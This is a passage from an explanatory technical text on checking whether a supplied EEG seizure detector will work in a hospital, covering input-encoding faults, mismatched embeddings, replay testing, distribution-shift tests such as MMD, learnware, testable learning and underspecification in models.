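| Pixels scaled from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 | up to 20% |
| Image rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

The scaling fault is hard to notice because the model still partly works. Black should be −1 but is entered as 0, which the model learned as mid-grey, so the whole picture looks washed out. The size of the loss also depends on the task. In models that locate objects, wrong colour order or scaling lowered the usual measure by up to 4 points, while a different resizing method lowered it by only 0.1. Two speech models lost a lot of accuracy when their spectrograms (tables of sound frequencies over time) were wrongly scaled, and spectrograms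 resemble EEG more than photographs do. The percentages don't carry over to seizure detectors, but they show that an encoding fault can reduce performance by far more than the difference between competing models.

Naming the resizing method doesn't fully specify the input, because software libraries can implement the same method differently. *SysNoise* (2023) trained a standard classifier, ResNet-50, on images resized with one library's "bilinear" method. The classifier scored 76.6% on test images resized with the same library and 75.3% on test images resized with another library's bilinear method. With the cruder nearest-neighbour method, it scored 72.2%. The order of steps also matters. *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (2018) got different input images depending on whether the program normalised the pixels before or after converting them from whole numbers to decimals.

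Developers can make a model less sensitive to some of these choices. In SysNoise, a model trained with a randomly chosen resizing method at each step had an accuracy between 75.8% and 76.4% across six methods, compared with 72.1% to 76.6% for a model trained with one method. This works because the resizing method has nothing to do with what the picture shows. The same approach would be a poor solution to the sampling-rate problem, because a detector trained on recordings with randomly mislabelled rates would have to ignore the difference between 5 and 10 hertz, which neurologists rely on.

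An encoding fault can also be mistaken for a problem with the patients or the equipment. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested a model on images from a cheap handheld ultrasound probe. Squashing each image into the model's input shape gave an average error of 49.45 millimetres, and the model underestimated the head circumference in every case because a compressed head fits a smaller ellipse. Adding blank borders to keep the proportions reduced the error to 16.59 millimetres with the same images and trained models. That was still 6.9 times the error on the original equipment, so the probe was a real problem, but testing only the squashed images would have made it look about three times as bad. A hospital should check the encoding before it blames a poor result on its patients or equipment.

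### Vectors of equal length from different models

Sometimes the input to a model is the output of another model. An embedding model turns a text, an image or a stretch of EEG into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that similar items get similar vectors. A search engine can store a vector for every document, compute one for each query and return the documents whose vectors have the largest dot product with it. (The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.)

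Vectors from two embedding models may have the same number of dimensions and still not be comparable. *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how the models are trained. The training loss usually depends only on distances or dot products between vectors, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated or reflected together. If Q is such a transformation, then (Qa)·(Qb) = a·b for any vectors a and b. Training therefore doesn't determine the vectors' overall orientation, and two equally good models can end up with different orientations.

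Suppose one model gives a document about cats the vector (1, 0) and a document about tax the vector (0, 1), and a second model does the reverse. Each model works perfectly alone, but if the documents keep their vectors from the first model and the second encodes the queries, a query about cats becomes (0, 1) and the search returns the document about tax with a perfect score.

Maystre and colleagues list five text models whose vectors all have 768 numbers, so a length check would not catch a swap between them. They found that retrieval "fails almost completely" when one model encodes the documents and another encodes the queries. A seizure classifier built on vectors from one EEG encoder would run the same risk if someone replaced the encoder.

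A partial repair is to rotate one set of vectors to match the other. An engineer encodes the same sample of documents with both models, arranges the vectors as the columns of matrices X and Y, and finds the rotation or reflection Q that minimizes the total squared difference between QX and Y. An exact formula gives this Q, and Maystre and colleagues found that about 10,000 documents were enough to estimate it in their tests. They also proved that if the two models' dot products differ by at most δ (as a root mean square), the average squared distance between matched vectors after rotation is at most δ√(2D), where D is the vector length. For D = 768, this bound is about 39δ. The squared distance between unrelated vectors of length one is typically about 2, so the bound is useful only when δ is below about 0.05. The distances they measured were well below the bound.

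How well the repair works is disputed. Maystre and colleagues found that, after rotation, pairing old document vectors with a stronger query model could substantially improve results on two of three search tasks. In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers should compare the repaired system with the old model, which they can always keep. In one upgrade they studied, the old model found 83.4% of the relevant documents in its top ten results and the new one found 88.1%, so a repair was worthwhile only if it exceeded 94.7% of the new model's performance. Rotation reached 46.8%, and the best of five kinds of repair reached 64%. Repair beat the old model for only one pair of models, both from the same family, and by a negligible margin. Zhao and colleagues used a collection of a million passages, several times larger than those in the earlier study, which may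 explain part of the disagreement. Encoding everything again with the new model is safer, and storing the model's name and version beside each vector would at least let a program prevent vectors from different models being mixed.

### What signatures and array types catch

Software tools can check more than the bare interface does. MLflow, a common tool for storing and running models, can save a signature with each model that lists the names and types of its columns or the type and shape of its arrays. It then rejects calls that don't match. Typed array libraries such as jaxtyping let a programmer name dimensions, like "channels" and "samples", and report an error when two arrays have different numbers of channels. If the programmer fixes the number of channels at 19, a transposed table with 1,024 rows and 19 columns also fails.

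These checks take little effort and are worth having, but a dimension named "channels" can hold the electrodes in any order. A range check can also catch some wrongly scaled inputs. Vehicle, a specification language that Cordeiro and colleagues describe, lets an engineer require every pixel to lie between 0 and 1, which excludes a photograph with values up to 255. But if a network was trained on pixels from −1 to 1, an image wrongly scaled from 0 to 1 would pass a check for that range. Vehicle also lets engineers write the encoding and decoding functions into the specification, and Cordeiro and colleagues knew of no other language that did.

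Kriens and Verbelen (2019) complain in *Software Engineering Practices for Machine Learning* that models don't check their input or output, so "any matching bit pattern is fair game". They propose that each model carry a list of capabilities that other programs can read and search. Their example is a model, trained on the MNIST dataset, that takes 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and returns one of ten digits. A program that needs such a model lists its requirements, and a tool finds a match.

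The idea is sound, but such a list can easily omit important details. The paper's example has no entry for how to scale the pixels, although the paper warns about this problem. The sample request also accepts a model trained on either MNIST, which contains grey images of handwritten digits, or SVHN, which contains colour photographs of house numbers. The two models would need quite different inputs. Developers can add their own entries, and for EEG they should include the sampling rate, electrode order, reference, filters and unit.

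Someone still has to fill in the entries correctly on both sides. A programmer could define separate types for volts and microvolts, so that mixing them causes an error. But if the code that opens the recording attaches the wrong type, every later check still passes. Nobody can work out the correct entries from the numbers alone, because the same table could hold four seconds of recording at one sampling rate or two seconds at twice that rate.

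### Replay inputs with known outputs

The most reliable approach is to run the developers' own preprocessing code instead of rewriting it from a description. For example, *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026) describes one shared function for padding, resizing and scaling. The developers published it with the model and made every code path to the model call it. Suppliers can also build simple steps into the model file, such as dividing by a constant or subtracting the average of the electrodes. They can include resampling only if the caller also passes in the sampling rate.

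The hospital should then test its whole system on inputs with known results. It asks the supplier for a few raw recordings, the arrays that the supplier's code makes from them, and the detector's outputs. It runs the raw recordings through its own software and compares the resulting arrays and outputs with the supplier's. Recordings with a seizure on only one side of the head are especially useful because they can reveal swapped electrodes that a seizure across the whole head might hide.

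Comparing the numbers themselves works much better here than comparing accuracy. An accuracy near 80% measured on 500 examples has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a fault that lowers accuracy by two points could easily be mistaken for chance variation. The same fault may be obvious when the hospital compares its array with the supplier's. The outputs won't match to the last digit, though, because computers round decimals and different machines add them in different orders. Qiu and colleagues found that just converting a model to run on a phone could reduce accuracy by 1–2%, so the hospital and the supplier have to agree on a tolerance.

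If the outputs differ by more than that, the hospital can compare intermediate values to find the cause. The ML-EXray software records the output of every layer of the network on the phone and in a reference version. For each layer, it divides the typical difference between the two (the root mean square error) by the range of that layer's values. A large difference at the input points to the encoding step, and a sudden jump at a later layer points to the software that runs the network. Qiu and colleagues used this method to trace one model's drop to 0% accuracy to a faulty implementation of one operation in its second layer. They could also test for a suspected error directly, for instance by swapping the red and blue channels and checking whether the arrays then matched.

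All this depends on a correct reference, which app developers often don't have, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Developers who write their own may repeat their mistake in it. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied what can be done without a reference. They planted faults in image models, such as reversed colours or rotated inputs, and gave the models to an AI agent that could run them and edit their internal numbers. Many image networks store the mean and variance that each internal channel had during training. The agent could compare these with the values on new images and look for the first layer where they differed. It repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 sound ones unchanged. The 12 faults it missed were all in models without trustworthy stored values. When the original model is available, Li and colleagues advise comparing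 with it first, since this finds most conversion faults directly.

The replay should include the decoding step, since faults occur there too. Li and colleagues shifted a model's list of classes by one place and swapped the coordinates of the boxes it drew around objects. Reading a seizure detector's two outputs in the wrong order would turn an AUC of 0.95 into 0.05.

Replaying the supplier's files tests the hospital's software but not its recording equipment. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) warns that hardware and drivers can clip peaks, disturb the timing or convert the number format before the data reach the model. The hospital can check by feeding a known signal into its amplifier, such as a 10 hertz, 50 microvolt wave on a single electrode. The wave should appear in the right row of the model's input, at 10 hertz and with the amplitude that the developers' reference and filters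 would give it.

### What a standard EEG format settles

Much of this work would be unnecessary if everyone stored EEG in the same way, and SzCORE is an attempt to standardise it. Its format requires the 19 standard electrodes in a fixed order, a common average reference and a sampling rate of 256 hertz, in a file type called EDF that most EEG software can read. The original recording must have been sampled at 256 hertz or more, so the Datteln recordings, at 200 hertz, would not qualify. The format also specifies how to record when each seizure starts and ends, which standardises part of the decoding step.

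Recordings that meet Dan and colleagues' requirements can still differ in their filters and voltage units, because the requirements specify neither. EDF files can record both, but a program has to read those entries and act on them. Some recordings in the largest public dataset lack one or more of the 19 electrodes, and Dan and colleagues fill the missing rows with zeros. The table then has the right shape, but a row of zeros could mean either that an electrode was missing or that it recorded no signal, and a detector may miss a seizure in that part of the head. The format also doesn't suit wearable devices with a few electrodes behind the ear, for which Dan and colleagues expect separate standards.

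## Compare the application's data with the training data

Passing the replay test shows that the hospital's recordings reach the detector in the right form, but not that they resemble the recordings it was trained on. The hospital can start checking this without labels, which helps because most hospitals have far more EEG than their neurologists could ever label. The result is hard to interpret, because the detector can be useless on one of two samples that look identical, or work equally well on two that look completely different.

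### Three kinds of distribution shift

As before, let p stand for probabilities in the training data and q for probabilities on the ward, with x for an EEG window and y for its correct label. The probability of drawing a particular window with a particular label factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y).

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which factor changes.

In a *covariate shift*, q(x) ≠ p(x) but q(y | x) = p(y | x). The ward has a different mix of windows, but a given window is as likely to be a seizure as it was in training. This could happen if the ward records its patients overnight, while the developers mostly recorded patients who were awake.

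In a *label shift*, q(y) ≠ p(y) but q(x | y) = p(x | y). Here, seizures are rarer on the ward than in the training data, but each class looks the same. The base-rate correction handles this case.

In a *concept shift*, the relation between input and label changes for reasons other than a new base rate, so q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). The eight-second discharges are an example if the ward's neurologists call them seizures and the developers' neurologists did not.

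Unlabelled recordings are often not enough to tell which kind of shift has happened. Suppose each window is either rhythmic or not, and that in balanced training data 90% of seizure windows and 10% of the others are rhythmic, so half of all training windows are rhythmic. Suppose only 10.08% of windows on the ward are rhythmic. A label shift to one seizure window in a thousand would produce this figure (0.001 × 90% + 0.999 × 10%), and a rhythmic window would then have a 0.9% chance of being a seizure. But a covariate shift could produce the same figure, and a rhythmic window would then still have a 90% chance of being a seizure.

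### How to compare two samples

Suppose the supplier shares some training windows, and the hospital reduces each window to 95 features by measuring the strength of the signal in five frequency bands at each of 19 electrodes. The simplest method compares one feature at a time. For every possible value of the feature, a program calculates the shares of training windows and ward windows below it, then finds the largest gap between the two shares, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If the two distributions are the same, and the samples contain m and n independent windows, this statistic exceeds roughly 1.36√((m + n)/(mn)) only 5% of the time. That threshold is 0.19 for 100 windows from each place, 0.061 for 1,000 and 0.006 for 100,000.

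With 95 features, about five will cross the threshold by chance even if nothing has changed. Analysts usually compensate by setting a stricter threshold for each feature, which makes real changes harder to detect. These tests also miss changes in how features combine. Suppose half the training windows have strong slow waves on both sides of the head and the other half have none. Suppose also that every ward window has them on one side only, left or right equally often. Each side then has strong slow waves in half the windows in both datasets, so no single-feature test would detect the difference.

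A classifier can find such combinations. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, describe the procedure: label every training window 0 and every ward window 1, then train a classifier to tell them apart. Let a be the share of training windows that it assigns to the ward and b the share of ward windows that it assigns to the training data. The divergence between the samples is

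D = 2(1 − (a + b)),

using the classifier with the smallest a + b among all those of a chosen type. D is 0 if the best classifier can only guess and 2 if it never errs. For the slow waves, a decision tree makes no mistakes, so D is 2. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, has to misjudge half the windows from one of the two places, so D is only 1. The result therefore depends on the type of classifier. Ben-David and colleagues add that finding the very best one is usually computationally intractable, so in practice analysts train an ordinary classifier and accept an approximation.

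More features make this method need more data. With probability 1 − δ, the true divergence exceeds the measured one by at most

4√((d log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m),

where m is the number of windows from each place and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of classifier is. A linear classifier on 95 features has d = 96. With 1,000 windows from each place and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.4, which is useless because D can't exceed 2. With ten features and 100,000 windows it falls to 0.15. These are worst-case figures. An analyst can get a more practical answer by scoring the classifier on patients it has not seen. If it still tells the two places apart, the difference is real, but if it fails, a better classifier might have succeeded.

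*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) needs no trained classifier. It uses a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two windows are. The Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), gives 1 for identical windows and approaches 0 as they move apart, and γ sets how quickly. Writing x and x′ for training windows and z and z′ for ward windows,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(x, z).

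The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is large when windows from the same place resemble each other more than they resemble windows from the other place. With the Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

For example, with the main rhythm in hertz as the only feature, the training windows might have values of 9 and 10 and the ward windows 8 and 9. With γ = 1, the kernel gives 1 for equal values, 0.368 for a difference of one hertz and 0.018 for two. The average similarity within each place, including each window's similarity to itself, is (1 + 1 + 0.368 + 0.368)/4 = 0.684. The average across places is (0.368 + 0.018 + 1 + 0.368)/4 = 0.439. So MMD² = 0.684 + 0.684 − 0.877 = 0.491.

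To find out whether 0.491 is large, the analyst pools the four windows, splits them into two pairs in every possible way and recalculates the value for each split. Two of the three splits give 0.491, and the third, which puts 8 with 10 and 9 with 9, gives 0.773. The observed value is the smallest possible, so these four windows provide no evidence of a shift. With real samples, the analyst shuffles the windows thousands of times and checks how often the result is at least as large as the observed value. The analyst has to keep each patient's windows together when shuffling, because otherwise two groups of patients from the same ward could look like different populations.

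Wu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Model Reuse with Reduced Kernel Mean Embedding Specification*, restate a bound on how large MMD can get by chance. For this kernel and 1,000 independent windows from each place, MMD stays below about 0.25 with 95% probability if the distributions are the same. With 100 windows, the bound is 0.78. It doesn't depend on the number of features, but irrelevant features can hide a real difference. If one normally distributed feature shifts by one standard deviation, the true MMD is 0.40 with γ = 1. Adding nine independent features that haven't changed lowers it to 0.011, far too small to detect with 1,000 windows. A smaller γ helps, as does choosing fewer and better features. Wu and colleagues note that kernel methods usually fail on raw pixels, so they applied theirs to features that a neural network had extracted.

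No method can rule out every possible difference. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) states that, even in simple cases, testing whether two distributions are close takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features. If a hospital's test finds no shift, its data may still differ from the training data in ways the test could not detect.

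### Learnware: a summary of the data with each model

So far the hospital has needed the supplier's training windows, which the supplier may be unable to share because of patient privacy. In 2016 Zhi-Hua Zhou proposed attaching a specification to each model so that people unfamiliar with the model can find out what it is good for. He called the combination a *learnware*. *Learnware* (Zhou and Tan, 2022) describes a market that would hold thousands or millions of such models. Tags first narrow the search to models with the right task, inputs and outputs. A statistical summary of each model's training data then shows which of them were trained on data like the user's.

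The summary is a short list of synthetic points z₁, …, zₙ with weights β₁, …, βₙ. The developer chooses them to resemble the m real training inputs x₁, …, xₘ as closely as possible, by minimising

‖(1/m) Σᵢ k(xᵢ, ·) − Σⱼ βⱼ k(zⱼ, ·)‖²

over all the weights and points. The expression k(x, ·) is the function that gives the similarity of x to any other point, so the first sum describes the real data and the second the summary. Multiplied out, the whole expression is MMD² again, with weighted averages for the synthetic points. Wu and colleagues start from the centres of clusters in the data. They then alternate between calculating the best weights for the current points, which has an exact formula, and moving the points a small step downhill. The developer publishes only the points and weights. A user calculates the MMD between their own unlabelled data and each summary, and picks the model with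 the smallest value.

Wu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained 20 models, each on one group of five related classes, such as five kinds of flower, and summarised each model's data with ten points. When a user's photographs all came from one group, the chosen model was right 86.2% of the time. Taking the most confident answer from all 20 models was right 43.0% of the time, and a single model trained on all the data was right 75.1% of the time. On a collection of newsgroup messages, the corresponding figures were 83.1%, 58.7% and 72.1%.

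These tests favour the method because one model's training data always matched the user's exactly, and choosing the right model also reduced the possible answers from 100 to five. For users whose data mix several groups, Wu and colleagues have a second procedure, which estimates the share of each group, generates artificial data in those proportions and trains a selector that sends each input to one of the models. When all 20 groups of photographs were mixed together, this procedure scored 68.8%, while the single model trained on everything scored 73.2%.

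In a more realistic test at the telecommunications company Huawei, engineers wanted to predict how much a new technology would improve each user's connection at a base station. The data could not leave the stations, so each of eight stations in turn used the models from the other seven, with summaries of 50 points. The root-mean-square error was 0.0279, compared with 0.0326 for averaging all seven models and 0.0363 for picking one at random. Two methods that needed the other stations' raw data did slightly worse, at 0.0285 and 0.0291.

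Zhou and Tan paired each input in the summary with the model's own output for it, so that the summary also describes what the model does. In their prototype market of 53 sales-forecasting models, a user with 200 to 1,000 labelled examples did over 20% better with the closest match than with a model trained on those examples alone. With 8,000 examples, the user's own model was about as good as the best one in the market. In *Beimingwu*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a public system of about 1,100 models and tested cases without an exact match. In one test, they trained 50 image models on four categories each and gave them to users whose photographs covered six categories. Reusing these models worked well for users with fewer than about 2,000 labelled photographs.

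### A 2026 application to wireless networks

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learnware for CSI Feedback*, apply the idea to mobile networks. A phone measures how radio signals travel between it and the base station, and one half of a neural network compresses the measurement. The phone sends the result to the station, where the other half reconstructs the measurement so that the station can aim its signal. Li and colleagues simulated 144 small areas, half in clear view of the station and half behind obstacles, and trained a small model for each. They summarized each area's data with a histogram of the directions in which the signal was strongest, instead of synthetic points. A station picks the model whose histogram is closest to its own by cosine similarity.

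The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the reconstruction matches the original. In a representative area in clear view, the chosen model scored 0.928 and a general model trained on all 144 areas scored 0.781, a gain of 18.8% for the chosen model. Behind obstacles, the chosen model scored 0.462 and the general model 0.293, a gain of 57.7%. Averaged over ten test areas of each kind, the chosen model's gains were smaller, at about 14% and 38%, but it achieved them even though the general model had roughly a thousand times as many parameters.

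The match was rarely perfect. The chosen model was among the best three of the 144 about half the time in clear view and about 30% of the time behind obstacles. Li and colleagues count a choice as accurate if its score is within 0.1 of the best model's, and by that standard about 95% of choices were accurate in clear view and 90% behind obstacles. But 0.1 is a wide margin behind obstacles, where the average score was only about 0.3. The choice also got worse as the test area grew. In clear view, the average score fell from 0.889 in an area of 5 by 5 metres to 0.652 in one of 5 by 50, although a small model trained on the larger area reached 0.844. Sample size was less of a problem, since histograms from 50 measurements gave over 98% of the score obtained with 10,000.

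Wireless feedback is probably an unusually good case for comparing inputs. The network's task is to reproduce its input, so the correct output is always known and the relation between the two can't change from place to place. A seizure detector has no such protection. Wu and colleagues' theory has to assume it, by supposing that one rule gives the correct label in every task. Under that assumption, and if the user's data come from the same distribution as some model's training data, they bound the chosen model's average loss by

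ε + Uη + a term that shrinks as the sample and the summary grow.

Here ε is a limit on every model's average loss on its own task, U is the largest possible loss and η is a limit on the distance between the user's data and the closest summary. The bound does not cover a user whose neurologists follow a different rule.

### Identical inputs with reversed labels

The smallest example of what input comparisons miss has one feature with two equally common values:

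Training data: 0 means non-seizure, 1 means seizure.
Ward: 0 means seizure, 1 means non-seizure.

The inputs have the same distribution in the training data and on the ward, so every method above would correctly find no difference. Because the labels are reversed, a detector that is right on every training example is wrong about every patient on the ward. A complete reversal is unlikely in practice, but a dispute over how to label eight-second discharges reverses the labels for one kind of window.

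Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that shows where this problem enters. Let H be a class of possible models and f the one in use. Then

err_ward(f) ≤ err_train(f) + ½D + λ.

The first term is the error rate on the training distribution, which a held-out test estimates. D is the divergence from the classifier test, except that the classifiers now have to be rules of the form "these two models in H disagree about this window". The last term is the smallest combined error that any single model in the class can achieve:

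λ = min over h in H of [err_train(h) + err_ward(h)].

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves this minimum. On the ward, f can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two models disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½D higher on the ward than in training. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The bound is therefore the sum of f's training error, h*'s errors in training and on the ward, and ½D.

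Suppose the detector's held-out error is 5% and D is 0.2. If λ is 4%, the error on the ward is at most 5 + 10 + 4 = 19%. If λ is 40%, the bound is 55%, which guarantees very little. The hospital can estimate the first two terms without labelling any of its own recordings. But λ includes err_ward(h), the rate at which a model disagrees with the ward's correct labels, which nobody can calculate without some of those labels. Stavropoulos (2026) confirms in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that λ can't generally be estimated without them. In the reversed example, every rule is wrong about each input in exactly one of the two places, so λ is 100%.

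Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in practice, since people in different places usually agree about what is spam or what is a noun. This assumption is reasonable for many tasks, but it is a judgement about the labels, not a finding from the data. Expert reviewers often disagree about seizures, so the hospital should be more cautious about assuming that λ is small.

The bound also suggests giving some training examples more weight until the training data resemble the ward's, and then retraining. Stavropoulos warns that this lowers D but can raise λ by any amount without anyone noticing. The bound is also hard to use for calculation. With finite samples it needs an extra margin that grows with the VC dimension, and for a large neural network this margin would normally push the bound above 100%.

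### Many measurable shifts do no harm

A detector can also be suitable when a test has found a shift, so the shift alone is not a reason to reject it. Suppose the training recordings contain a trace of mains interference at 60 hertz and the ward's recordings contain it at 50 hertz. A classifier could tell the two apart every time, which gives the maximum divergence of 2. But if the detector first removes everything above 40 hertz, the interference won't affect its predictions. More generally, a detector has the same error rate in both places if it uses only some part g(x) of the information in a window, and g(x) and the label y have the same joint distribution in both.

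A shift in the data can even raise accuracy. The hypothetical detector from the first section was right on 95% of all recordings but 98% of those from adults. If a hospital that treats only adults installs it, and its patients resemble the adults in the training data, accuracy rises to 98%. A large enough sample would still clearly show that the hospital's patients differ from the training data, since none are children.

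Large samples also make trivial differences statistically significant. With 100,000 independent windows from each place, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of 0.01 is well above the significance threshold, but few people would expect it to matter clinically. Similarly, when Li and colleagues tested each of their 144 wireless models on the other areas' data, performance fell more gradually than the similarity of the histograms, so models often worked well in areas whose data looked noticeably different.

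Ben-David and colleagues chose their measure with this problem in mind. The strictest way to compare two distributions is to take the largest difference in probability over all possible sets of inputs. They call this overly strict because it counts differences that can't affect any model in the class. It also can't be estimated accurately from finite samples. Their measure, D, counts only sets on which two models in the class disagree. Stavropoulos uses a narrower version, from earlier work, that considers only disagreements with the model in use.

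A hospital that finds a shift should therefore identify which features differ and check whether the detector relies on them. It can test some features without labels. For example, if it adds weak 60 hertz interference to its own recordings and the detector's outputs stay the same, the difference in mains frequency is probably harmless. If the shift involves the patients' age or the shape of their discharges, the hospital can't simulate it so easily and will need labelled recordings.

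### Algorithms that certify a model or refuse

Since 2023, theorists have designed algorithms that decide for themselves whether a shift is dangerous. In *testable learning with distribution shift*, which Klivans and colleagues introduced, an algorithm receives labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from the new setting. It must either produce a classifier or refuse. The definition has two conditions:

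- *Soundness:* if the algorithm produces a classifier, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error in the new setting is at most ε.
- *Completeness:* if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the algorithm produces a classifier with probability at least 1 − δ.

The soundness condition applies when some rule in a known class labels every example correctly in both settings. If no rule does, the error limit becomes a constant multiple of λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on λ. Their algorithms assume nothing about the new inputs but make strong assumptions about the training inputs, which must follow a known and convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian (the bell curve in many dimensions). The rule must also be fairly simple, such as a halfspace, which assigns one label to everything on one side of a flat boundary.

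One of their algorithms compares moments, which are averages of products of features, such as the average of feature 1 times feature 2. It makes no predictions if any moment up to degree k differs too much between the new inputs and the training distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and predicts from the polynomial's sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match, its average is nearly the same in both settings. The method therefore suits rules that lie between two polynomials that are close together on average. It soon requires a lot of computation, since checking every moment up to degree four for 95 features means calculating about 3.8 million averages.

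For halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, a more efficient method also tolerates many harmless shifts. It uses the training data to locate the boundary precisely, then checks how many new inputs lie so close to the boundary that their labels are still uncertain. The distribution of inputs far from the boundary can change without causing a refusal. For general halfspaces, this method can need exponentially many samples, so Klivans and colleagues had to combine it with moment matching.

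Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict a number. The method requires training inputs that are bounded or rarely take extreme values, and a limit on how extreme the labels can be in the new setting. The paper proves that the limit on labels is unavoidable. Its fastest algorithm covers networks with a single hidden layer, and running times grow steeply with depth.

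Completeness is a weak guarantee for a hospital, because it lets the algorithm reject inputs whose distribution differs even slightly from that of the training data. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an algorithm for a more tolerant version, which must also accept small shifts. Another approach lets the algorithm abstain on individual inputs instead of rejecting all of them. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that the two approaches are equivalent if they must work for every training distribution. For some specific distributions, though, researchers know an efficient algorithm only for the approach that accepts or rejects all the inputs together.

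Stavropoulos removes a repeated error term from the usual guarantee. If the best rule in the class is wrong 5% of the time and the data hasn't shifted, then λ, the sum of that rule's errors in the two settings, is 10%. The usual guarantee adds the best training error again, which raises the bound on error to 15%. Stavropoulos's version leaves out that extra 5%, so its bound is 10% plus ε.

These algorithms certify only classifiers that they train themselves, so a hospital can't use them to check whether an existing seizure detector will work on the ward. A deep network trained on EEG is also unlikely to meet their assumptions. Even if it did, the guarantee would still include λ, and the hospital would need labels from its own patients to estimate it.

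## How training can leave needed behaviour undetermined

A hospital that compares its recordings with a detector's training data is judging one of many detectors the supplier could have produced. Changing only the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights, would usually have produced a different detector with almost the same held-out score. If the pipeline is underspecified in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, the supplier shipped one of these detectors more or less by chance.

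### More unknowns than equations

D'Amour and colleagues compare the problem to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. For a very simple seizure detector the comparison is exact. Let r be the strength of rhythmic discharges in a window and m the strength of muscle activity, both scaled from 0 to 1. The detector computes

score = a·r + b·m

and raises an alarm if the score is above 0.5. Training has to find a and b. Suppose every seizure in the training recordings was a convulsion, so that r and m are both 1 in each seizure window and both 0 in all the others. If the score should be 1 for a seizure and 0 otherwise, every seizure window gives the same equation, a + b = 1, and the other windows give 0 = 0. One solution is a = 1 and b = 0, a detector that relies only on the brain. Another is a = 0 and b = 1, which relies only on the muscles.

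Both detectors classify every training and held-out window correctly, because all the windows come from the same kind of recording. Ten thousand more of these windows wouldn't distinguish the detectors, since r = m in each one. But when a child on the ward has a seizure without moving, the window has r = 1 and m = 0. The brain detector scores it 1 and raises the alarm, while the muscle detector scores it 0 and misses the seizure. The muscle detector also raises a false alarm when a healthy child chews.

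Real signals are never perfectly correlated, but a near-perfect correlation can still leave the needed behaviour undetermined. If one training window in a thousand shows a seizure without movement, the muscle detector's accuracy is 0.1 percentage points lower than the brain detector's. On a held-out test of 10,000 windows, an accuracy near 95% has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so most developers would treat the two scores as equal.

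The general definition uses R(f), the average loss of a model f on the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues write F\* for the set of near-optimal models that a pipeline could return. With F for all the models the pipeline can represent, and ε for a difference in loss too small for the developers to care about, this is roughly

F\* = {f in F : R(f) ≤ lowest possible R + ε}.

A held-out test estimates R(f), which is nearly the same for every model in F\*, so the test result can't be used to choose among them. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, list the random seed, the order of the training data and the hardware among the arbitrary choices that can determine which model the pipeline returns. They describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. F\* may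 well contain a detector that meets all the requirements, but nothing in the pipeline makes that detector more likely to be returned than the others.

A large F\* is harmless if all its members behave acceptably on the ward. Two networks can have completely different weights and still give the same answers everywhere. A large F\* becomes a problem when its members differ in some behaviour that the application needs.

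### One growth rate, two epidemics

D'Amour and colleagues show how large the differences can be with a standard model of epidemics that has only two unknowns. Let S be the fraction of the population that can still catch the disease and I the fraction currently infected. Then

dS/dt = −βSI
dI/dt = βSI − I/D,

where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. At the start almost everybody is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts fix this one number, and many pairs of β and D produce it.

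| | Short infection | Long infection |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β | 0.3 per day | 0.15 per day |
| Infectious period D | 5 days | 20 days |
| Early growth rate β − 1/D | 0.1 per day | 0.1 per day |
| R₀ = βD | 1.5 | 3 |
| Infected at the peak | 6.3% | 30.0% |
| Infected by the end | 58% | 94% |

R₀ is the average number of people that one infected person infects when everybody else is susceptible. If both epidemics start with one infected person per million, each has about 20 per million after 30 days. The two figures differ by less than 0.02%, so no realistic test on early data could tell the models apart. Yet in a town of 100,000, one model forecasts a peak of about 6,300 people ill at once and the other about 30,000.

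The peaks come from a formula that Gog and Hollingsworth (2021), in *Epidemic interventions*, derive in a few lines. From the two equations, the quantity S + I − (ln S)/R₀ stays constant throughout the epidemic. At the start S is almost 1 and I almost 0, so the constant is 1. Infections peak when dI/dt = 0, which happens when S = 1/R₀. Putting this value into the constant quantity and solving for I gives

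I_max = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀.

At the peak, 6.3% of the population is infected if R₀ = 1.5 (1 − 1.405/1.5), and 30.0% if R₀ = 3 (1 − 2.099/3). The early data determine β − 1/D, but the peak depends on β × D.

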